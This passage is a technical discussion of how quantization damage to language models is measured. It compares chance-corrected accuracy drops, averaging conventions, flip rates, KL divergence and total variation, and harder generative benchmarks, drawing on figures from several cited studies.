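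The choice of formula affects one of the main conclusions of *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026), which compares three models with their 8-bit versions on five Bangla benchmarks and reports both absolute and relative drops. The paper concludes that reading comprehension, measured with the yes/no test BoolQ-BN, stayed stable in all three model families, while reasoning suffered more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the relative drop was 5.6% on BoolQ-BN, 22.4% on the Bangla version of PIQA and 57.4% on a commonsense test. But its BoolQ-BN score fell from 53.9% to 50.9%, so it lost three of its roughly four points above the 50% expected from guessing. On the Bangla PIQA it fell to 49.7%, just below chance. The quantized GPT-OSS-20B scored at or near chance on all five benchmarks, so its results are not evidence that comprehension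 survives quantization better than reasoning. The other two models do support that claim, since they kept BoolQ-BN scores of about 91% and 85%.

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment*, reject plain accuracy ratios for this reason. They cut the weights of Qwen3-4B to about 1.64 bits each and reported the chance-corrected recovery, which is 100 minus the chance-corrected drop:

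| Benchmark | 16-bit | About 1.64 bits | Plain recovery | Chance-corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 66.0% | 61.6% | 93.3% | 72.3% |
| PIQA | 74.2% | 68.1% | 91.8% | 73.9% |
| HellaSwag | 59.5% | 52.9% | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| LAMBADA (OpenAI version) | 59.9% | 52.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% if chance is zero |

The correction reverses the order of all four benchmarks. WinoGrande goes from the highest plain recovery to the lowest corrected recovery, while LAMBADA moves from last to first.

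Differences in chance scores can also distort claims that quantization hurts some skills more than others. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that a heavily quantized Qwen3-1.7B retained at least 80% of its score on most knowledge and commonsense tasks but only about half on MATH-500 (mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and HumanEval+ (programming). Guessing scores close to zero on those three tests, whereas many commonsense tests have two or four options. If the retention figures are plain ratios of the quantized score to the original, some of the gap comes from this difference in chance scores. For example, a model that retains 80% of a 65% score on a two-option test scores 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

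### Choosing the chance level

Uniform guessing is sometimes too low a floor. About 62% of the answers in the English BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. Malik and colleagues therefore set the floor at whichever scores higher, uniform guessing or always giving the most common answer.

The chance-corrected formula can mislead when the original model scores near or below chance, as Yao and colleagues' collapsed model shows. On BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 37.8%, about the score for answering "no" every time. With C at 50%, the chance-corrected drop is 198%, or about twice the original model's above-chance accuracy. Setting C at 62% makes the result even larger, because the formula then divides by the 0.4 points between the original score and C. On WSC, a small pronoun test, the original model scored 37.5%, below the 50% chance level, and the collapsed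 one scored 63.5%. The formula turns this 26-point gain into a 208% loss because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

The chance-corrected drop is therefore usable only when the baseline is well above the floor. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) tested quantized Llama 3.1 models on Open LLM Leaderboard V2, a set of hard benchmarks whose published scores already have chance subtracted and run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. The ratio of two such scores is already a chance-corrected recovery. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.7 in 16 bits and 5.7 in an 8-bit floating-point format, which is a recovery of 154% from a difference of about 1.5 points in raw accuracy. Kurtić and colleagues consider recovery unreliable so close to guessing, so they looked for the worst-affected tasks only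 among those with a baseline above 40.

LAMBADA has no answer options, and Malik and colleagues give no corrected figure for it. Zero is a reasonable floor for a model that picks words at random. A model that always picked a name from the passage would score somewhat higher, since many of the missing words are names that have already appeared.

### Percent and percentage points

Ahmadian and colleagues write that their 52B model with 4-bit weights had "only a 3.6% relative drop" in mean performance over eight tasks. Their table gives means of 77.31 and 73.72, a difference of 3.59 percentage points and a relative drop of 4.6%. Averaging the eight separate relative drops, as their methods section prescribes, also gives 4.6%. The published 3.6% is therefore the absolute drop, mislabeled as relative.

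The LAMBADA comparison that follows has the same problem. The paper compares an 8.6% degradation for the 52B model with 29.5% for BLOOM-176B. The first figure is a drop in points, from 75.47 to 66.85. The second comes from tests in *GLM-130B* (2022), where BLOOM-176B fell 29.5 points on LAMBADA, from 64.37% to 34.83%. Both figures are in points, so the comparison is fair, and the 52B model also loses less in relative terms, at 11.4% against 46%. Comparing these figures with other percentages in the paper can mislead, because some of those, such as the 1.36% loss for weak weight decay, are relative.

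The paper also gives three different results for the 52B model at W8A8: a 0.24% loss, a 0.26% loss and a 0.08% gain. In the table, the mean rises from 77.31 to 77.39, which matches the gain if it is measured in points. The 0.24 figure happens to match the 13B model's absolute drop.

Percentage points and relative percentages are easy to confuse when accuracies are themselves percentages. Hossain and colleagues write that LLaMA-3.1-8B lost under 1% in absolute terms on every benchmark, but their table shows it falling from 35.8% to 33.3% on Bangla MMLU. That is a loss of 2.5 points, or a relative drop of 7.0%. The relative drop is about 23% after subtracting the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options. Writing "points" for differences and "percent" only for ratios avoids most of the confusion, and printing both scores lets readers catch any remaining errors.

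### Averaging over tasks

A relative drop over several tasks depends on whether the division or the averaging comes first. In their training experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues divided first, which gives every task equal weight. Kurtić and colleagues average the scores first and then take the ratio. Their order gives a task more weight the higher its baseline score, as the formula shows:

relative drop of the mean = Σ(Aᵢ − Qᵢ) / ΣAᵢ = Σ (Aᵢ / ΣAⱼ) × (relative drop on task i)

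For the 52B model, averaging the scores before computing the relative change gives nearly the same result as averaging the relative changes, because all eight baselines lie between 61 and 86. The results differ more when some baselines are very low. To recover accuracy lost in quantization, Yao and colleagues trained each quantized layer of their 1.3B model to imitate the original layer. The resulting model's mean accuracy over 19 tasks was 41.5%, against 42.4% for the original, a relative drop of 2.1%. The mean of the 19 relative drops is 6.5%. Most of the difference comes from two question-answering sets, TriviaQA and WebQs, on which the original scored only 7.4% and 2.9%. The quantized model lost about 42% of each score, or only 3.1 and 1.2 points.

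Both figures are correct. The 2.1% describes the total points lost, and the 6.5% describes the typical proportional loss per task. A paper that reports "average degradation" without stating whether it averaged before or after calculating the relative change could mean either.

Both kinds of average can hide a task that has failed completely. If the 1.3B model had dropped to zero on LAMBADA and kept its scores on the other 18 tasks, its mean would have fallen from 42.4% to 39.1%, a recovery of 92%. Even the collapsed version has a recovery of 68%, because it still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The spurious gain on WSC alone adds 1.4 points to the collapsed version's mean.

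An average can also mix units. One of the eight tasks in the Cohere study, Paralex, is scored by likelihood instead of accuracy, so it has no chance level to subtract, and a chance-corrected average would have to leave it out. For the four standard tests, where correction is possible, the 52B model's mean relative drop is 8.2% and its mean chance-corrected drop is 14.2%.

### Apparent gains

Sometimes the quantized model scores higher than the original, which makes the drop negative and recovery greater than 100%. Hossain and colleagues report such values unchanged. Their 8-bit Qwen-2.5-7B beat the original by 0.6 points on Bangla MMLU, 0.5 on the commonsense test and 0.1 on PIQA. They treat these gains as measurement noise, though they mention that quantization might act as a mild regularizer, reducing overfitting in the original weights. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates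 What They Remove* (2026) also attributes a retention above 100% to noise, in a test with just 256 positions.

An average should include gains as well as losses. If quantization had no effect, scores would still rise slightly on some tasks and fall slightly on others by chance, and the changes would roughly cancel. Setting every gain to zero would leave only the losses, so the average would show a drop that quantization didn't cause.

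A gain in an average can come from a single task, so the individual task scores still need checking. The 52B model's 0.08-point improvement at W8A8 depends on one question in the 100-question portion of COPA, where the score rose from 81 to 82. The mean of the other seven tasks falls by 0.05 points. In Kurtić and colleagues' study, the 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 3.1 8B has a recovery of 101.2% on Leaderboard V2, and a two-point rise on GPQA accounts for the whole gain.

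Khan and colleagues found that rounding to 6 bits raised accuracy by 1.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B (95% interval 1.0 to 2.5) and by 0.9 points on Qwen3-1.7B (0.3 to 1.5). They don't claim that 6 bits improve a model. Small models tend to favour particular answer letters, and rounding may have weakened that preference without improving the model's understanding of the questions. When Khan and colleagues averaged each model's answers over four orderings of the options, which cancels a preference for one letter, the gains shrank to 1.1 and 0.8 points, and the interval for Qwen3-1.7B included zero.

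When the baseline score is weak, it can rise even if quantization has ruined the model. Yao and colleagues also quantized a 350M model with the same standard method. Its perplexity rose to about 176,000 and its LAMBADA score fell to zero, but its score on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, rose from 29.4% to 30.2%. They describe this as "reasonable performance". Chance is 25% and the model can't predict text, so the score is more likely due to luck or a fixed answering pattern.

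### What to report

A paper helps readers most by printing the baseline and quantized scores for every task. With these and the chance levels, readers can calculate any of the measures and see which tasks affect an average most. A paper with room only for a summary should give the baseline mean, the change with its unit, whether the change was calculated before or after averaging, and the worst single task. It should also report whether any gains were altered or removed.

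The sign of the change also needs a definition. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which compares quantized models for serving many users, gives scores in the 16-bit rows and changes in points in the other rows, and notes that negative is worse. In Hossain and colleagues' tables, a negative number means that the quantized model did better. Both conventions are fine, but a reader who applies one paper's convention to the other will mistake improvements for losses and vice versa.

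The choice of checkpoints matters as much as the formula. Hossain and colleagues compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a file named gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16. Shining Valiant is a series of fine-tuned models, so the quantized file probably differs from the baseline in training as well as in precision. Some of the 57.4% drop may therefore come from fine-tuning rather than quantization.

An adequate summary for the 52B model would be: "With 4-bit weights, mean accuracy on PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA fell from 77.8% to 71.4%, a drop of 6.4 points, or 8.2% of the 16-bit mean. The largest chance-corrected drop was 18.5%, on WinoGrande, where chance accuracy is 50%."

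## The case for measuring how far the model's behaviour has moved

An accuracy change compares only how many questions each model gets right, so it can miss changes in which questions they get right. If quantization turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the absolute, relative and chance-corrected drops in accuracy are all zero.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argue that changes in a model's behaviour matter because people want a quantized model to be a drop-in replacement for the original. Someone who has tested a 16-bit model and adjusted the prompts until its answers were acceptable wants the quantized version to give the same answers. They therefore separate capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, which measure how far a compressed model's behaviour has moved from the original's, and want papers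 to report both.

Their simplest distance metric is the percentage of flips, meaning test items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, uses the names Quant Hurts for changes from right to wrong and Quant Helps for changes from wrong to right. For N items,

accuracy change = (helps − hurts) / N

flip rate = (helps + hurts) / N

The flip rate is never smaller than the accuracy change and can be much larger. A reader who has both numbers can work out what share of answers changed from right to wrong and what share changed from wrong to right.

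### Flips behind a stable accuracy

Dutta and colleagues tested five chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. They used six quantization schemes: GPTQ with 8-bit weights, GPTQ with 4-bit weights, SmoothQuant at W8A8, AWQ with 4-bit weights, and the 8-bit and 4-bit modes of the bitsandbytes library. AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations. The paper labels the 4-bit bitsandbytes mode W4A4, although the library normally rounds only the weights in this mode. The seven tasks were the usual four, the easy and hard parts of the science test ARC, and MMLU.

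Here are the results for Llama 2 7B chat on the usual four. Each cell gives the accuracy change in points, then the flip rate:

| Benchmark | 16-bit accuracy | GPTQ, 8-bit weights | GPTQ, 4-bit weights | bitsandbytes 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 66.5% | +0.04 / 0.50% | −2.87 / 8.27% | −2.05 / 9.63% |
| HellaSwag | 75.5% | +0.05 / 0.29% | −0.40 / 3.88% | −1.06 / 4.63% |
| PIQA | 77.2% | +0.05 / 0.27% | 0.00 / 4.87% | 0.00 / 6.09% |
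| WinoGrande | 66.5% | −0.39 / 0.55% | −0.87 / 8.60% | +0.47 / 10.26% |

On PIQA, the bitsandbytes 4-bit model gets as many items right as the original, but 112 of the 1,838 items change, 56 from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right. On WinoGrande, it gets six more items right than the original, because 68 become right and 62 become wrong.

Flips can also distinguish between methods with similar accuracy. The 8-bit versions from GPTQ and bitsandbytes both score within 0.2 points of the original on PIQA, but GPTQ flips 0.27% of the items and bitsandbytes flips 2.88%.

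Dutta and colleagues summarise their results as accuracy changes of 0 to 2% with up to 13.6% flips. A few drops are larger, including the 2.87 points on LAMBADA. The 13.6% comes from Llama 2 7B with SmoothQuant on MMLU, where accuracy also fell by 2.4 points. The WinoGrande result above, with 10.3% flips and a slight gain in accuracy, is a better example of answers changing while accuracy is preserved. Larger models generally have fewer flips. With bitsandbytes 4-bit, the 70B model's flip rates were between 2.8% and 5.8% on the same four tests.

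These rates leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the count by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. PIQA and WinoGrande have only two options, so such changes can't happen there.

Later studies on larger test sets also found that accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 31,275 questions to a 27-billion-parameter model that picks from fixed options. In the 4-bit version, 436 right answers became wrong and 430 wrong answers became right, so it got six fewer right than the original. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit copies of three small models with their originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, while 948 to 1,240 answers changed in each direction. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter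 model scored 49.8% at about 6 bits and 49.5% at 8 bits, but 15.8% of its answers differed between the two. Some answers also change without any quantization, for example when different software runs the same model.

### Why the flips nearly balance

The near-balance is surprising at first, because a model that gets 75% of a test right has three times as many right answers to lose as wrong answers to correct. If each question has four options, a wrong answer can also change to one of two other wrong options.

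Dutta and colleagues explain it with the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding shifts the scores a little, so it mostly changes answers that were nearly tied. Here are six invented items with two options each. The gap is the correct option's log-probability minus the wrong option's, so a positive gap means a right answer:

| Item | Gap before | Shift from rounding | Gap after | Answer |
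|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 | Stays right |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +1.7 | Stays right |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Stays right |
| 4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Right to wrong |
| 5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Wrong to right |
| 6 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −0.6 | Stays wrong |

The model gets four of six questions right both before and after quantization, but two answers flip. Most of its right answers are unlikely to change because the score gaps between the options are large. On near-ties the model is close to guessing, so about as many answers are wrong as right, and random shifts move similar numbers in each direction.

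The measurements fit this account. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B chat had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. The bitsandbytes 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model gets about 632 right and 368 wrong, so quantization turns about 32 right answers wrong and changes about 49 wrong ones. If those 49 were spread randomly over the other three options, about 16 would become right. The published accuracy and flip rates imply that about 24 did, presumably because the correct option was often a close second. With 32 losses and 24 gains, accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, although 5.6% of the items flip.

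Gains and losses should balance less well on LAMBADA, because a wrong answer that changes becomes correct only if it matches one exact word. With GPTQ at 4 bits, Llama 2 7B went from right to wrong on 287 LAMBADA items and from wrong to right on only 139. The two counts were much closer for the 34B and 70B models.

Random shifts may be only part of the explanation. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 study by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, which found that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. The fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point.

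### Written answers

Flips are more common when the model has to write out its reasoning. Dutta and colleagues ran GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, on three large models. Command R+, a model from Cohere, scored 69.5% both in 16 bits and in the bitsandbytes 8-bit mode, but 12.4% of its answers flipped, 82 from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right. Llama 2 70B chat's score rose from 43.3% to 44.2% at 4 bits, while 18.3% of its answers flipped. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the flip rates were 2% to 5%. A long solution contains many places where two tokens are nearly tied, and a different choice at any of them can change everything that follows.

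They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. For Llama 2 70B chat, the scores mostly fall as the flip rate on MMLU rises:

| Version | Flips on MMLU | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 7.43 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 0.26% | 7.23 |
| bitsandbytes 8-bit | 3.32% | 7.06 |
| SmoothQuant W8A8 | 3.73% | 7.00 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 4.05% | 6.94 |
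| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 4.26% | 6.80 |
| bitsandbytes 4-bit | 5.65% | 7.02 |

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because score differences of about 0.2 points may come from the grading. The GPTQ 8-bit version lost that much even though it has almost no flips. The SmoothQuant version of Llama 2 13B scored 6.86, higher than the original's 6.52. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grades, but the same noise affects the losses.

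Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's responses themselves and judged both bitsandbytes versions significantly worse than the original. In one of their ten examples, the question is what happens to a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. The 16-bit model answered that the radius and period both increase, which they mark as correct, while the 8-bit and 4-bit models answered that the radius decreases. But the 16-bit model's explanation is also faulty, because it keeps the potential energy constant while the satellite climbs. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement is subjective, and describe flips as a warning that may or may not show up as worse output.

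### KL divergence and total variation

A flip needs an answer to cross a boundary. A model that goes from 95% to 55% confidence in the right option has changed a lot without flipping. KL divergence and total variation measure such changes by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the quantized model's,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

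TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

where both sums run over all tokens v. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two quantized versions, the second of which moves the probabilities exactly twice as far:

| Token | Original | Mild quantization | Stronger quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| row | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| swim | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| fish | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

For the stronger quantization,

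TV = ½ · (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10

KL = 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.40) + 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.45) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.15) = 0.112 − 0.047 − 0.041 = 0.024

The mild version has a total variation of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 0.006, so doubling the shift doubles total variation but roughly quadruples KL. The stronger version also changes the decision, since its top token is now "swim".

Total variation (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, report its complement, 1 − TV, as the expected acceptance rate. This is the highest probability that the two models would pick the same token if their random draws were coordinated. For the stronger version, this rate is 90%.

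KL divergence is harder to interpret because it has no upper limit. It becomes very large if the quantized model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the original model. To score a whole text, the evaluator runs both models on it and averages the per-token values.

### Why noise barely moves perplexity

Gains and losses can cancel in perplexity, too. Perplexity is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the words in a text. Suppose a model gives three words the log-probabilities −0.5, −1.5 and −4.0. The average is −2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4. If quantization changes the first two to −0.8 and −1.2, the average and the perplexity stay the same, although the first word's probability fell from 61% to 45%.

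Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia text before and after quantization, and found that the differences were roughly symmetric around zero. They then added random noise to the chat version's log-probabilities. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 reduced the share of words that the model ranked first from 61.3% to 42.5%, while the reported perplexity stayed at 5.70.

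That experiment overstates the case. Once noise has changed every token's probability, the probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the reported perplexity was apparently calculated without rescaling them. With independent noise, rescaling would raise log perplexity by about the KL divergence, reported as 1.86, which would bring perplexity to around 37. Noise therefore does raise perplexity, but small noise raises it very little because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift.

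Real quantized models show this. llama.cpp, a popular program for running quantized models on ordinary computers, can report KL divergence and the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. Its documentation page, llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, gives these results for Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text:

| Format | Perplexity increase | KL divergence | Changed top tokens | Change in the correct token's probability, 1st and 99th percentiles |
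|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 0.04% | 0.0014 | 2.3% | −3.7 and +3.5 points |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 0.35% | 0.0055 | 4.0% | −6.8 and +6.4 points |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 2.8% | 0.031 | 8.1% | −19.6 and +12.1 points |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 56% | 0.445 | 28.9% | −87.2 and +25.9 points |

At 6 bits, perplexity barely changes, but the model's most likely token differs from the unquantized model's in one case out of 25. The gains and losses in probability are nearly symmetric at this precision, which the documentation interprets as added noise. At 2 bits, the losses are much larger than the gains, so the model has become worse at predicting the text.

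### From divergence to changed decisions

In the llama.cpp results, KL is about 80 times as large at 2 bits as at 6 bits, but only seven times as many top tokens change. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied this relation in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included several kinds of quantization, pruning (setting weights to zero), removing whole layers and adding random noise. For each copy, Felicio measured KL, total variation and the share of changed decisions on the same text.

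The share of top tokens that changed closely followed total variation. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means about 4% of the top tokens changed.

The share of changed decisions grows roughly with √KL, because the shift in a margin is proportional to the disturbance in the model's scores, while KL is proportional to the square of that disturbance. But the factor that converts √KL into a share of changed decisions ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. An average KL of 0.01 could therefore mean anything from 1.3% to 5.7% changed decisions.

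Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose each of 100 tokens in one text has a KL of 0.01. In another text, 96 tokens have a KL of zero and four have 0.25. The average is 0.01 in both, but the square roots add up to 10 in the first and 2 in the second, so the first should have about five times as many changed decisions. Maths solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain, while ordinary prose is closer to the first.

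This makes KL risky for comparing compressors across papers. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more changes had the smaller divergence:

| Where the two copies were measured | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
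| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Within one paper that uses a single model and text, KL ranks compressors almost perfectly.

The ratio is near one because compression disturbs a model's scores much as random noise would. A noise model that uses only the original model's probabilities and the measured KL divergence predicts the ratio with a median error of about 3%. No theorem guarantees a ratio near one. Felicio proves that the top token can't change unless total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the two leading probabilities. In the three-token example the gap is 0.10, so a change requires a total variation of at least 0.05. This limit would allow far more changed decisions than compressors cause.

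Computer code was the hardest test. Felicio registered five predictions before generating Python solutions with eight of the models. The ratio to total variation held for all eight, at 0.98 to 1.05, and so did the square-root law. The other three predictions, all about KL, failed for at least half of the models. One was that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a shared KL curve. It failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%, though most of the earlier results would also have failed this strict test.

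A second registered test used three new models and included versions running on real low-precision software. The ratio stayed in the expected range for 37 of 38 such versions. On code, however, the median ratio for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, was 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99. Granite 3.3 8B narrowly missed the same minimum. The test could not assess 8-bit floating point because 10 of the 12 runs in that format produced invalid numbers.

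Felicio recommends counting changed decisions directly when both models are available, and using total variation to interpret published results. Agreement with the original model is what matters in speculative decoding, because a small or quantized draft model proposes tokens and the full model keeps only those it agrees with. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.

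### Divergence on zero-shot benchmarks

Qamar and colleagues brought total variation to the kind of benchmark that quantization papers usually report. They ran five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PIQA, MMLU, BoolQ and the causal reasoning test CausalBench, in 16 bits and in five llama.cpp formats down to 2 bits. That makes 120 runs. Qamar and colleagues scored the answer options in the usual way, but measured total variation only at the end of the prompt, where the first token of the answer would come. Some of their PIQA results:

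| Model and format | Accuracy | Flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 77.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit mixed (Q4_K) | 77.1% | 2.72% | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit uniform (Q4_0) | 77.2% | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit mixed (Q2_K) | 74.6% | 10.72% | 0.257 |
| Mistral 7B, 16-bit | 78.8% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit uniform (Q4_0) | 76.9% | 4.08% | 0.030 |
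| Teuken 7B, 16-bit | 68.9% | – | – |
| Teuken 7B, 4-bit uniform (Q4_0) | 68.7% | 4.84% | 0.560 |

The mixed 4-bit format keeps more bits for sensitive parts of the network. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has nearly the same accuracy and memory use as the uniform 4-bit format, but the uniform format has four times the total variation and 50% more flips.

Total variation doesn't predict flips across models here. The uniform 4-bit versions of Llama and Mistral both flip 4.08% of the items, although their total variations differ sevenfold. This doesn't contradict Felicio's ratio, which compares total variation and top tokens at the same positions. A PIQA answer depends on the probabilities of two complete solutions, and much of the shift at the first token may involve words that begin neither solution.

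Accuracy can be badly misleading about how far a model's behaviour has moved. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.3% to 62.2% at 2 bits, the score for always answering "yes", while 72% of its answers flipped. Gemma 2B answered "yes" to every BoolQ question at every precision, so none of its answers flipped, even though its total variation reached 0.27 at 2 bits. On CausalBench, Gemma 2B answered "no" to every question at 16 bits, and 98.7% of its answers flipped in the uniform 4-bit version. Its accuracy fell only from 50.1% to 48.9%, because the test has almost equal numbers of both answers.

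Qamar and colleagues say that divergence measures fidelity to the original model rather than correctness. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that divergence no longer ranks models by benchmark quality when they are close to the baseline.

Helcig and colleagues set a separate target for each idea. A "task-lossless" model keeps its benchmark accuracy within sampling variation, which in practice means at least 99% recovery on average. A "distribution-lossless" model has an expected acceptance rate of about 99%, which means a total variation of about 0.01. Two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made with the methods QTIP and YAQA, had recoveries of 99.9% and 99.5% but acceptance rates of only 95.4% and 96.2%. With Helcig and colleagues' own method, meeting the first target required 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, and meeting the second required 5.0 to 6.6.

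The stricter target can matter even when accuracy does not fall. On GSM8K, a 4-bit Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than the original but generated 2.9% more reasoning tokens, which increases the compute needed per answer. A 5.7-bit version built for the stricter target generated no more reasoning tokens than the original.

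## The case for harder and newer tasks

Some researchers would rather replace the existing benchmarks than use flips and divergence to get more information out of them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, argue that quantization research has relied too much on perplexity and on older tests such as ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU, which have become too easy for current models and may have leaked into their training data. Rounding mostly changes answers that were nearly tied, and an easy test has few of those, so mild damage changes few answers. The tasks are also short. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, note that earlier studies rarely went beyond 2,000 tokens of input and 100 tokens of output.

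### Scoring text and writing it

Suppose quantization makes a model favour the wrong third token in a HellaSwag ending. The correct token's score drops, but the benchmark supplies the text, so the model still gets the correct third token as context for the fourth. When a model generates text, the third token it chooses becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

Rounding has more chances to derail a longer answer. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so at each token, independently, a 40-token answer would stay on track 96% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Real models do far better, because most of the tokens that rounding changes are harmless and models can correct their mistakes.

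In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied how errors arise in the long answers of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B largely kept its accuracy with 4-bit weights. With 3-bit AWQ, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

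The original model reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 19 of its 72 errors, and the 3-bit model did so in 139 of its 265. When Lotfi and colleagues ran both models on identical text, the probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and hardly at all at mathematical symbols. Lowering the scores of 50 such words during generation reduced the number of abandoned answers by up to 58%, while lowering the scores of random tokens had no consistent effect. Much of the damage therefore came from unnecessary reconsidering, which can't happen on HellaSwag because the model doesn't choose what to write or when to stop.

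The 1.5B model at 3 bits is an extreme case, though. A 14B model from the same family lost only 4% on average with the same method.

### Losses on instruction following and hallucination

Lee and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets. They used GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Their HellaSwag and WinoGrande prompts contained worked examples, so these runs were not zero-shot, but the scoring still compared given options. The newer tests included IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a length limit, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Here are their scores for Llama 3.1 405B, with chance already subtracted on MMLU-Pro:

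| Version | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.40 | 85.00 | 94.84 | 76.18 | 60.01 |
| FP8 | 88.32 | 85.63 | 95.38 | 72.44 | 59.67 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 88.17 | 85.48 | 94.24 | 72.90 | 59.11 |
| SmoothQuant W8A8 | 87.53 | 85.95 | 92.72 | 70.34 | 18.24 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 88.04 | 86.35 | 94.84 | 47.52 | 58.63 |

The AWQ version lost 29 points on IFEval, and the SmoothQuant version lost 42 on MMLU-Pro. Yet they had the two highest WinoGrande scores, and both stayed within a point of the original on HellaSwag. Someone who ran only those two tests would have seen nothing wrong with either model. The need to generate text can't fully explain the difference between tests, because MMLU-Pro scores given options, as WinoGrande and HellaSwag do, and the AWQ version lost nothing on GSM8K, where models write out their solutions.

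The smaller changes in this table are less reliable. Lee and colleagues write that they did not measure the original 405B model because the runs would have taken over 30 days, and they don't explain where the 16-bit row comes from. Three of the four quantized versions beat that row on MMLU by 1.7 to 1.9 points, which suggests that the baseline came from a different setup, but a mismatch of that size is too small to account for losses of 29 and 42 points.

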